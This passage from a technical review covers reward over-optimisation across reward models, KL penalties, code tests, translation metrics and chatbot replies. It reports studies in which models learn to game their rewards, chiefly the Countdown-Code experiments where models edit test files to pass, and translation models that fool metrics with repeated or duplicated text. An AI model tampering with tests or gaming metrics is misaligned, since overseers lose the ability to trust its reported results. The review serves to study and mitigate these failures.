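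Real reward models do better than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates, and correctness was 6 percentage points lower with 32. For three others, choosing among two or more candidates gave worse programs than taking a single one. One of these had 340 billion parameters, so large models can have this problem too. The study didn't test more than 32 candidates, and large errors could still appear beyond that number.

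Gui and colleagues prove that the true-reward curve turns at most as many times as the relation between an output's score rank and its true reward does. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve never turns more than once, which leaves four possible shapes: it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their claim is true only if the relation between score rank and true reward also turns at most once.

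A developer can find a safe number of candidates by collecting true rewards for a sample of outputs and stopping where the true reward peaks. On the six bad combinations, Gui and colleagues' version of this check improved on always using 32 candidates by 9 percentage points. Khalaf and colleagues also try a softer selection rule, in which a candidate's chance of being chosen grows exponentially with its score. In a test with a proxy deliberately made wrong for only the top 5% of responses, this rule got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n when there were 50 or more candidates. This rule also needs a sample of true rewards, to set the temperature.

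### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurement of this effect, using GPT-3 models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimised a language model against each proxy. The "true" reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the optimised model to the starting model, these formulas fitted the curves:

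$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors cancel it. The first formula peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

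Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors the true reward always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

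Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements are used as the true reward.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified model, true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the largest possible gain is roughly

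$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log M\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $M$ is the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. Raising $K$ beyond $\log M$ can't help, because the data contain no more information about which outputs are good. For best-of-n, $K$ is about $\log n-1$, so the number of worthwhile candidates grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

If every comparison is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true rewards, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99% of the variation in the best result from their smallest proxy. But $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

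### The KL penalty and its limits

The usual protection in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A reward model typically learns from outputs like the starting model's, so its scores should be most reliable close to that model. Aouad and colleagues' result also supports having some limit. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

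The penalty has a deeper weakness, because it charges for changes in probability and takes no account of whether they do harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL cost, while its outputs are no better than before. Suppose the starting model's scores exceed any value $t$ above 1 with probability $1/t^2$, and that the extreme scores are all errors. The new model makes scores above $t$ more common, raising their probability to $1/t$:

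| Scores above | Old probability | New probability | Rise in average proxy score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.0008 |

The proxy gain is the same in both rows, but the penalty in the second is about one forty-fourth as large. Further into the tail, the penalty for the same gain is smaller still. If the errors instead have light tails and are independent of true reward, weakening the penalty lets true reward grow without limit, provided that true reward has no upper bound.

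Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models, including Starling 7B-alpha, looked light-tailed, which suggests this particular failure is less likely with them. But light tails don't rule out systematic error, and a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model was among those that led to worse program choices in Gui and colleagues' tests. Kwa and colleagues also concede that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

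A low KL divergence is also weak evidence of safety. *Better Call Reward*, a 2026 study of a model trained on legal questions, recorded the following early in reinforcement learning (*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions):

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44% |
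| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33% |

By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon, but far fewer answers were correct. Training logs often report divergence per token, and a developer watching that figure would have seen nothing alarming, even though the divergence for a whole answer may be much larger.

A KL penalty adds little to best-of-n because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore describes best-of-n as already regularised in effect, unless $n$ grows exponentially. In the example with three outputs, however, increasing $n$ from 4 to 16 was enough to lower the true reward.

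Huang and colleagues explain why a reward model that is accurate on average gives little protection against choosing bad outputs. A model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 can be wrong by a full unit on 1% of outputs, and selecting for high scores may favour that 1%. If the best answer is equally rare, the developer can't tell from the score whether a rare high-scoring output is excellent or a mistake. They prove that in this case every selection method loses at least 0.25 in true reward in the worst case. Their method limits the influence of high scores on rare outputs. It can't beat that bound, but it prevents extra candidates from making the result worse.

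### Cheating that passes the tests

Automatic tests, which seem safer than learned reward models, still accept any program that passes, including one that has tampered with the test. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying what happens when such programs enter a training set. The model gets an arithmetic puzzle as two program files, one for the solution and one containing the test, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle, which a separate program checks exactly. The model cheats when it earns the proxy reward without earning the true reward.

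OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. The filter removed its honest failures, so for the puzzles it couldn't solve, the only solutions left in the training set were cheats.

The researchers trained eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two learned to cheat under reinforcement learning on the proxy alone, while the other six got better at the puzzles. Several of those six also learned to cheat when SFT on the filtered solutions came first. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, and Qwen3-8B reached a similar level. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and the researchers don't know why.

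All the models cheated close to 0% of the time immediately after SFT, so a test at that point would have found very little. The few bad examples mattered because reinforcement learning can amplify cheating only if the model sometimes cheats and is rewarded for it.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the proportion of cheats in training sets of exactly 2,000 solutions, using three small models:

| Model | Cheating after RL, 5% cheats in the SFT data | Cheating after RL, 10% or 20% cheats |
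|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |

More contamination made cheating start sooner, and in two of the models it also made cheating more common. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of cheats matters, whereas other work found that a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset. But the training set stayed the same size, so the number of cheats rose with the proportion, from 100 to 200 to 400, and either could explain the result. Honest examples may also offer some protection. Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60% of puzzles after reinforcement learning alone, compared with the 19% it reached after SFT on data that were 95% honest.

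A control provides the clearest evidence that the cheats caused the damage. When the researchers removed every cheat before SFT and repeated the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. This filter needs the true reward, but only once for each training example. Penalising detected tampering during reinforcement learning also worked, and it needs only a program that checks whether the files have changed. Telling the model not to tamper reduced cheating too, but its ability to solve the puzzles collapsed or stalled.

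The cheating partly carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% over all of training. The model cheated in a different way there, which suggests that it had learned something more general than one trick. These figures are less exact than those for the puzzles, because another language model judged which solutions cheated, and it agreed with human judges well but not perfectly.

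### When the filter removes every cheat

Removing the cheats worked in Countdown-Code, but filtering on the final answer alone can still leave a problem in the data. In 2025, researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems where one of the visible tests was wrong. A solution could pass every test only by including a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

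They first generated solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and 28% were hacks. They then drew ten solutions per problem, selected ones that were not hacks, and used a language-model judge and manual checks to remove any remaining hacks. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that led to it. They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these with the original instruction still in the prompt, and another with the instruction removed.

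On new problems of the same kind, the first copy hacked less than before training. The second hacked more, even though every answer in its training data was honest. This is probably because the filter checked only the answers, while likelihood training raised the probability of everything the model wrote, including its reasoning. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. Training on these traces with the instruction removed from the prompt taught the model to think about passing tests without being told to.

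Filtered SFT allows this because any behaviour of the source that the filter doesn't check for stays in the training target. Here, the source was a model instructed to cheat.

The same 146 solutions also raised hacking in GPT-4o. Hacking fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. But in every model tested, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. A model can sometimes pass on traits to copies of itself through patterns that no reader would notice, so an effect that also appears in other models probably depends at least partly on the visible content of the reasoning.

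The result may not generalise, because it comes from one type of programming task and a very small training set. Many of the traces were also openly suspicious, so a filter that checked the reasoning as well might have caught them. The researchers also reported that the honest data produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. That comparison is misleading, because the training on hacks kept the instruction to hack in the prompt, so the model could have learned to hack only when instructed. The most useful missing experiment is training on the answers without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the honest programs would be enough to cause it, and removing suspicious reasoning would not prevent it.

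## Machine translation: automatic metrics as rewards

No program can test a translation the way unit tests check code, so developers score translations with automatic metrics. They have also tuned statistical translation systems on these metrics since at least 2003, and neural systems since the mid-2010s.

### From copying references to minimum risk training

*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) repeats two criticisms of likelihood training from earlier work. The model is trained only on reference prefixes, and its loss counts errors word by word, whereas people judge and metrics score whole sentences. A third reason to train on a metric has since become important. Some learned metrics can score a translation using only the source text, so developers can train on languages with hardly any reference translations.

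The "risk" in minimum risk training is the expected loss of the model's outputs, with the negative of a metric as the loss. Minimising it is the same as maximising expected reward. Since nobody can sum over every possible translation, Shen and colleagues did the following for each source sentence:

1. Sample up to 100 translations from the model, remove duplicates and add the reference.
2. Score each candidate against the reference.
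3. Rescale the model's probabilities so that they add up to one over this set $S$:

$$Q(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

4. Adjust the model to raise the average score under $Q$.

Differentiating that average gives

$$\alpha\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\big[r(y)-\bar r\,\big]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under $Q$. Candidates that score above the average of their set become more likely and the others less likely. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.005, which makes $Q$ almost uniform. Model 1's probabilities for the four translations of the German sentence (0.40, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05) all become about 25%, so a rare candidate counts as much as a common one.

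The table gives each candidate's bracketed weight, first with the true reward and then with a simplified BLEU that counts shared words and word pairs and penalises short outputs.

| Candidate | True reward | Weight | Simplified BLEU | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The reference | 1.0 | +0.48 | 1.00 | +0.57 |
| B. Good paraphrase | 0.95 | +0.43 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| C. Reversed meaning | 0.1 | −0.42 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
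| D. "I don't know" | 0 | −0.52 | 0 | −0.43 |

C shares the word pairs "The contract" and "to tenants" with the reference, while B shares only "does not". Training on this score would therefore lower the probability of B, the correct paraphrase, more than that of C, in which the contract binds every tenant. A second reference with different wording would reduce the problem.

Shen and colleagues' results are consistent with that. Minimum risk training raised BLEU over likelihood training by 5.2 to 7.2 points on Chinese–English test sets, but by only 1.4 points on English–French and 1.6 on English–German. They suggest that one reason is that their Chinese–English data had four references per sentence, while the French and German data had one. Another may be that Chinese and English are less closely related than the other pairs. Two human judges also compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations.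 They preferred the minimum risk system's translation in 54% and 53% of cases, and the likelihood-trained system's in 22% and 25%.

The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) cites a 2016 system for which reinforcement learning raised BLEU but did not improve its results in human evaluation. It also notes that such training rarely improved on the stronger models available by 2019.

### Whether the reward mattered

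Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, raised a more basic doubt about whether the reward causes the improvement. They trained a German–English system by policy gradient with a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

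They suspect that both gains came partly from what they call the peakiness effect. Suppose a model gives its most likely next word a probability of 90%, and training samples one word and reinforces it. Nine times out of ten, the sample is this top word, and its score rises by 0.1 units. The tenth time, the sample is another word, and the top word's score falls by 0.9. These changes cancel out on average, but each context comes up only a few times in training, so in most contexts the top word becomes more likely. A sharper distribution puts less probability on poor continuations, which can improve translations without any information from the reward.

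Choshen and colleagues also simulated choosing a single word from a vocabulary of about 30,000, using a real system's starting probabilities. The policy gradient made the best word the most probable within 100,000 steps only if that word had started out ranked second. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps, because training almost never sampled it. In the real system, when the reference word was not the most probable, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

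They also prove that the sampled form of minimum risk training doesn't maximise expected reward. This flaw seems less serious, because in their three-output example the method settles at an expected reward of about 0.5605, when the best possible is 0.5625.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the doubt in two settings. When the model had already learned from the data used for reinforcement learning, they too found little: BLEU rose from 34.12 to 34.68 at best. The second model came from a different kind of text and had to adapt:

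| Training on the new kind of text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU as reward | 22.62 |
| The same, with the average reward subtracted | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on the references | 29.38 |

The constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any other method but brought no improvement, except for a gain of 0.09 points with a lower learning rate. Minimum risk training achieved three quarters of the gain from training on the references, even though it gave the model only scores. Subtracting the average reward also helped, because it let training push the model away from bad samples.

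So Choshen and colleagues were probably right about the small improvements to well-trained systems that made up much of the literature. But when a model has room to improve, training does move it toward higher reward, so the reward's faults matter more.

### A hotel review for every sentence

Yan and colleagues looked for such faults by training translation models on likelihood, then using minimum risk training to optimise one metric at a time while tracking the others. Three of their metrics, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, are neural networks trained to predict translation quality. BLEURT compares a translation with a reference, COMET also uses the source text, and UniTE can do either. A fourth metric, BERTScore, uses a pretrained language model to compare the words of the translation and reference, but is not trained on human ratings.

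These are the changes for English–German, where the likelihood-trained model had a BLEU score of 28.4:

| Metric optimised | Change in that metric | BLEU | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% | +4% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | +19% | −32% | +3% | +19% |

(A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative. The UniTE figures are for the version that uses only the reference.)

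The model trained on BLEURT had stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same clumsy German sentence praising a hotel's location and staff, and for another 386 it produced a copy that differed in one capital letter. Together, these two strings made up 36% of its output. BLEURT scored the hotel sentence at 0.87 when the reference was "123" and at 0.90 when the reference was "a".

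The subject reflects the English–German training data, which contain many hotel reviews, many of which say that the room was clean and comfortable. Raunak and colleagues had already shown that a translation model can output a common training target for unrelated source sentences. Here, once such a sentence appeared among the candidates, BLEURT gave it a high score and training made it more common. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT has the same weakness because its own training set included synthetic examples derived from translation data. That is plausible, but the evidence is only that the outputs resemble the reviews. Retraining both the translation model and BLEURT without the reviews would be a proper test.

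BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, led to a different failure. A German–English model trained on it produced long strings of "Mallorca!", presumably because a word that has already appeared twenty times is easy to predict.

BLEURT failed as a reward when the model translated from English into German or Chinese, but not when it translated into English, where the other metrics stayed steady or improved. For English–German, the failure came late in training. BLEURT peaked after 5,750 steps, and COMET and UniTE rose with it early in the run. A developer watching only BLEURT would have seen steady progress throughout.

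COMET and UniTE were more robust: training on them caused no collapse in any of the six language directions. But BLEU scores fell in all six. This could mean that the translations kept the meaning but moved away from the reference's wording, as B does, or that they got worse in ways the learned metrics don't detect. We can't tell which from the metrics alone. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a fault in a metric only if some other metric doesn't share it.

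Two remedies stopped the collapse. One was to mix the likelihood loss back in, at 40% or 60% of the total, and the learned metrics still improved. The other was to combine BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET. With BLEURT alone, the test outputs were only as varied as a set of about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination, practically every test sentence had its own translation again.

### Tuning and judging with related metrics

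Collapse is easy to see, but it is harder to detect when a model still translates well and its scores overstate its quality because the developer tuned and evaluated it with the same metric. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference, a term that also covers tuning with one metric and evaluating with a closely related one. They studied two common cases.

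In the first, the deployed system uses a metric to choose its output. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples a pool of translations, scores each one as if the others were references, and returns the one with the best average score. With edit distance as the metric and a pool of 20 from Model 1, containing 8 copies of A, 10 of B and one each of C and D, it returns B, which is on average 1.7 edits away from the pool, compared with 2.0 for A. In a similar pool from Model 2, with 10 copies of C and one of B, it returns C, which reverses the meaning, at an average of 1.65 edits. The method finds the translation most typical of the pool, so it filters out rare errors but not ones the model makes often.

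Pombal and colleagues applied it to English–Chinese translation, using Tower-v2, a language model built for translation, and pools of 20 candidates. The baseline chose the most likely token at each step. The metric chrF counts shared character sequences, and CometKiwi is a metric related to COMET that needs no reference translation.

| How the system chose its output | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
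|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| Highest average COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| Highest average BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

On each metric, the system guided by that metric scored highest. Choosing by COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point, which would normally be a convincing improvement, but chrF and BLEU fell by about four points. The COMET and BLEURT results also conflicted on which of the two systems had improved, though they were consistent in the other three language directions.

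In the second case, a metric filters the training data. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small general-purpose model, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They picked the pairs either at random or by highest score on the metric, which uses only the source and the translation.

| How they chose the training pairs | chrF | BLEU | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
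|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.36 | 21.70 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| By CometKiwi | 26.57 | 26.16 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| By xCOMET | 26.13 | 24.16 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| By MetricX | 24.04 | 23.07 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Again, each filter scored best on its own metric. But filtering by CometKiwi improved every score, including chrF and BLEU, which have little in common with it, so the benefit is probably real. Filtering does less damage because the metric is used only to select existing translations and is never applied to the trained model's outputs, so training does not search for the metric's weak points. Filtering also removes much of the noise in ordinary web data.

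A common precaution is to tune with one metric and evaluate with another. This works only if the two metrics have different errors. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the winner's real gain was 1.25, and a second proxy with independent errors would also give 1.25. If the two proxies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second gives 1.88, which overstates the gain by half. Learned translation metrics often share training data and network designs, so their errors probably overlap. Pombal and colleagues compared individual translations and found that choosing outputs by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less than choosing by COMET did. Even among translations whose chrF had not changed, choosing by COMET raised COMET scores by almost two points on average.

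Metrics based on shared words or characters penalise good paraphrases, so the four-point fall in chrF may exaggerate the harm, just as COMET exaggerates the benefit. Only human judgements can show whether the translations got better or worse.

### Automatic and human rankings

The annual WMT conference collects such judgements when it ranks translation systems submitted by developers. One 2024 entry, a version of Tower-v2, used minimum Bayes risk decoding with COMET. According to Pombal and colleagues, the automatic ranking placed it first in all 11 language pairs, but the human ranking did not. The automatic ranking combined MetricX with a version of CometKiwi and did not use COMET, so this is a real case in which different but related metrics failed as a check.

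The same data show that the problem is hard to correct afterwards. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely various metrics agreed with human judges when comparing the Tower entry with other systems (1 is perfect agreement). They also tested their own correction, MintAdjust, which learns from unaffected translations to predict the COMET score from the scores of several other metrics.

| Metric | Agreement, all rivals | Agreement, strongest rivals |
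|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| MetricX | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| COMET | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| MintAdjust | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Switching from COMET to MetricX didn't help, and switching to chrF made the results much worse. Against the strongest rivals, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678, and there was practically no difference over all rivals. A version that drew on more systems and used only reference-based metrics reached 0.87 over all rivals, a more useful gain. Every method did much worse among the best systems, where developers most need a reliable ranking.

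The organisers of the following year's competition applied this lesson when they released the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which was based on automatic metrics. They warned that it might favour systems that use quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose their outputs, and that the human ranking would replace it. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the human evaluation. It covered 60 systems but could include only half of the 30 language pairs, and for most of those, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation. The other pairs, like most of the world's languages, still depend on metrics.

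### Quality estimation where references are scarce

When a language has few existing translations, a developer may have to train on a metric that needs no reference translation. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way in *Mending the Holes*, using only untranslated text. The model wrote eight translations of each sentence, MetricX estimated their quality from the source, and reinforcement learning with GRPO favoured those that scored above the average of the eight.

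With MetricX as the only reward, the models found several blind spots:

- They translated into the wrong language. MetricX judges whether the meaning matches but doesn't check which language the user asked for. LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, used the wrong language 7.7% of the time before training and 92.4% afterwards.
- They repeated or paraphrased the source instead of translating it. MetricX can give a perfect score to an exact copy of the source.
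- They added content or left it out.
- They supplied their own reference. MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, which it reads as a further piece of text after the translation. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to write its translation twice, so that MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that matched perfectly. It ended up doing this every time, though the larger models never did.

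Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward. A language identifier gives any translation in the wrong language the minimum score, −25. For the rest, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\text{MetricX}(x,y)+20\times\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where MetricX runs from −25 to 0. $P$ is the share of words in the translation that an aligner can match to a source word, and $R$ is the share of source words that it can match to the translation. Added content lowers $P$, and omissions lower $R$. Since aligners also reward copying, a further program first masks any passages in the wrong language.

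The alignment term has its own weakness, because it penalises a missing "not" no more than any other missing word. If the aligner matches words as a person would, A scores 0.92 on the German sentence, because "does" has no German counterpart. C scores 0.91, because only "nicht" is missing. B scores 0.83, because it leaves out "für" and also contains "does". After multiplying by 20, C, which reverses the meaning, gets 1.5 points more than B, which is a good paraphrase, and the MetricX term has to make up the difference.

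Still, the checks worked well together. The table gives results for LLaMAX. The BLEU column uses spBLEU, a version that works across many languages, for translation into seven test languages. The xCOMET scores cover the same directions, with outputs in the wrong language counted as failures.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% | 83 | 18.8 | 69.5 |
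| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.7 | 73.0 |
| All three parts | 4.4% | 65 | 20.9 | 72.4 |

In the third row, with the language check in place, xCOMET rose above its starting value, but BLEU fell five points below its own, and the outputs were much longer than the references, which averaged 62 tokens. A developer relying on learned metrics would have chosen this version over the full one. For this reason, Liu and colleagues used BLEU to choose the weight of 20. On a validation set, raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased BLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 and made the scores on both learned metrics slightly worse.

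The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the SFT baseline, they had LLaMAX generate 32 translations of each sentence, then fine-tuned it on the translation that scored highest under the full WALAR reward. The averages cover up to 1,414 language directions. NLLB is an older model built only for translation.

| Model | BLEU | xCOMET | MetricX error (lower is better) |
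|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX | 17.3 | 65.0 | 7.4 |
| LLaMAX, SFT on the chosen translations | 18.8 | 67.3 | 6.7 |
| LLaMAX, reinforcement learning | 19.5 | 71.3 | 5.4 |
| NLLB | 24.3 | 71.2 | 4.8 |

Copying achieved about 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning when measured by BLEU, but only 36% when measured by the two learned metrics. Part of reinforcement learning's lead may therefore be interference, since MetricX supplied the reward and xCOMET is the same broad type of metric. BLEU may also be missing real improvements. The comparison with NLLB is ambiguous in the same way, because the trained LLaMAX matches NLLB on xCOMET but scores almost five points lower on BLEU.

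Two further tests suggest that much of the improvement is real. The average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model used as a judge, rose from 57 to 67. Human judges also compared LLaMAX's translations before and after reinforcement learning in two language directions. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases, called 34% ties and preferred the original in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. The human judges did not compare reinforcement learning with the SFT baseline, the comparison most affected by the choice of metric.

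### Using a proxy to repair a mismatch

Despite these failures, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) argue against going back to copying references in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*. They argue that translation already has a mismatch between the task and the data, because people want the best translation, while a likelihood-trained model learns to produce whatever its training corpus contains, including its faults. Their method, Direct Quality Optimization, is a variant of DPO that uses a quality estimation model in place of human preferences.

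They applied it to some of a multilingual model's languages, and translation improved in all of the model's languages, including those left out of the training, according to both metrics and human judges. The model could probably already translate into the omitted languages better than it usually did, and the proxy taught it a general preference for its better outputs, since the training can't have taught it those languages' vocabulary or grammar. Liu and colleagues also saw gains in target languages that their training had not included.

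This is a good argument for using a proxy when the metric is more reliable than the data. Even a mediocre metric can tell reasonable translations from the mismatched sentences in a noisy web corpus. The argument is weaker for careful human translations, where differences in quality may be smaller than the metric's errors. If a preference for better translations can spread to languages outside the training set, a metric's faults may spread too, including to languages for which the developer has no one to read the output.

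## Dialogue: many good replies and unreliable signs of approval

A message in a conversation has far more good replies than a sentence has good translations, because a translation has to match its source. "What do you want to do tonight?" has thousands of good answers, but a recorded conversation contains only the one that somebody gave. That person may have been joking, arguing or trying to end the conversation, so a natural reply can still be a bad example for an assistant. Developers have therefore tried to derive a reward from people's reactions to chatbots, but people often react well to flattery too.

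### Generic replies

The first neural chatbots, in the mid-2010s, learned from film subtitles and social media posts with the ordinary likelihood loss. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained one on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines for *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. When they asked it "How old are you?", the top-ranked reply was "I don't know", and actual ages ranked much lower. For "What are you doing?", the top replies included "Get out of here" and "Oh my god!", which are more plausible in a film than from an assistant. The subtitle files didn't identify the speakers, so some training pairs joined lines from different scenes.

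"I don't know" appeared in only 0.45% of the training sentences, yet that reply and three other stock phrases, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of the model's output. This happens because one fixed wording can outrank many good alternatives, much as a copied sentence can in translation.

The table shows this with invented probabilities for replies to "How was the film?". Hundreds of other specific replies, none more likely than the one in the second row, make up the remaining probability.

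| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability after any message | Score, $\lambda=0.5$ | Score, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | −1.96 | 0 |
| "Brilliant, I'd see it again" | 1 in 125 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.23 | 5.3 |
| "The ending made no sense" | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.46 | 6.2 |
| "Ending brilliant the again" | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 trillion | −5.76 | 9.2 |

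"I don't know" is the likeliest reply, even though 98% of people gave a different one. It is just as likely after any other message, and Li and colleagues used this to identify generic replies. Their score subtracts a penalty for replies that are common everywhere:

$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p(y)$$

At $\lambda=1$, this measures how much more likely the message makes the reply. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains the idea by working backwards from the reply: "I don't know" can answer almost any question, so nobody could guess the question from it. The full penalty also favours nonsense, as the last row shows, because nonsense is extremely rare everywhere. A smaller $\lambda$ should prevent this, but Li and colleagues still got ungrammatical replies, so they penalised only the first few words, which largely determine the rest. In a second version, the model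 produced a long list of candidates, which they reranked with the help of another model that predicts the message from the reply.

Both versions kept likelihood training and changed only how the system chose its output. On Twitter conversations, reranking raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and more than doubled the variety of word pairs. Human judges preferred the reranked replies by a small margin, but they were following instructions to prefer specific replies to generic ones. Some of the new replies were specific but irrelevant. On the subtitle data, for example, the first version answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world."

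The survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) attributes stock replies to a loss that counts only one next word as correct, and describes later methods that penalise repeated or very common words. Current chatbots train on replies that people or models wrote to be helpful, so stock replies are no longer their main weakness.

### Word overlap and human judgement

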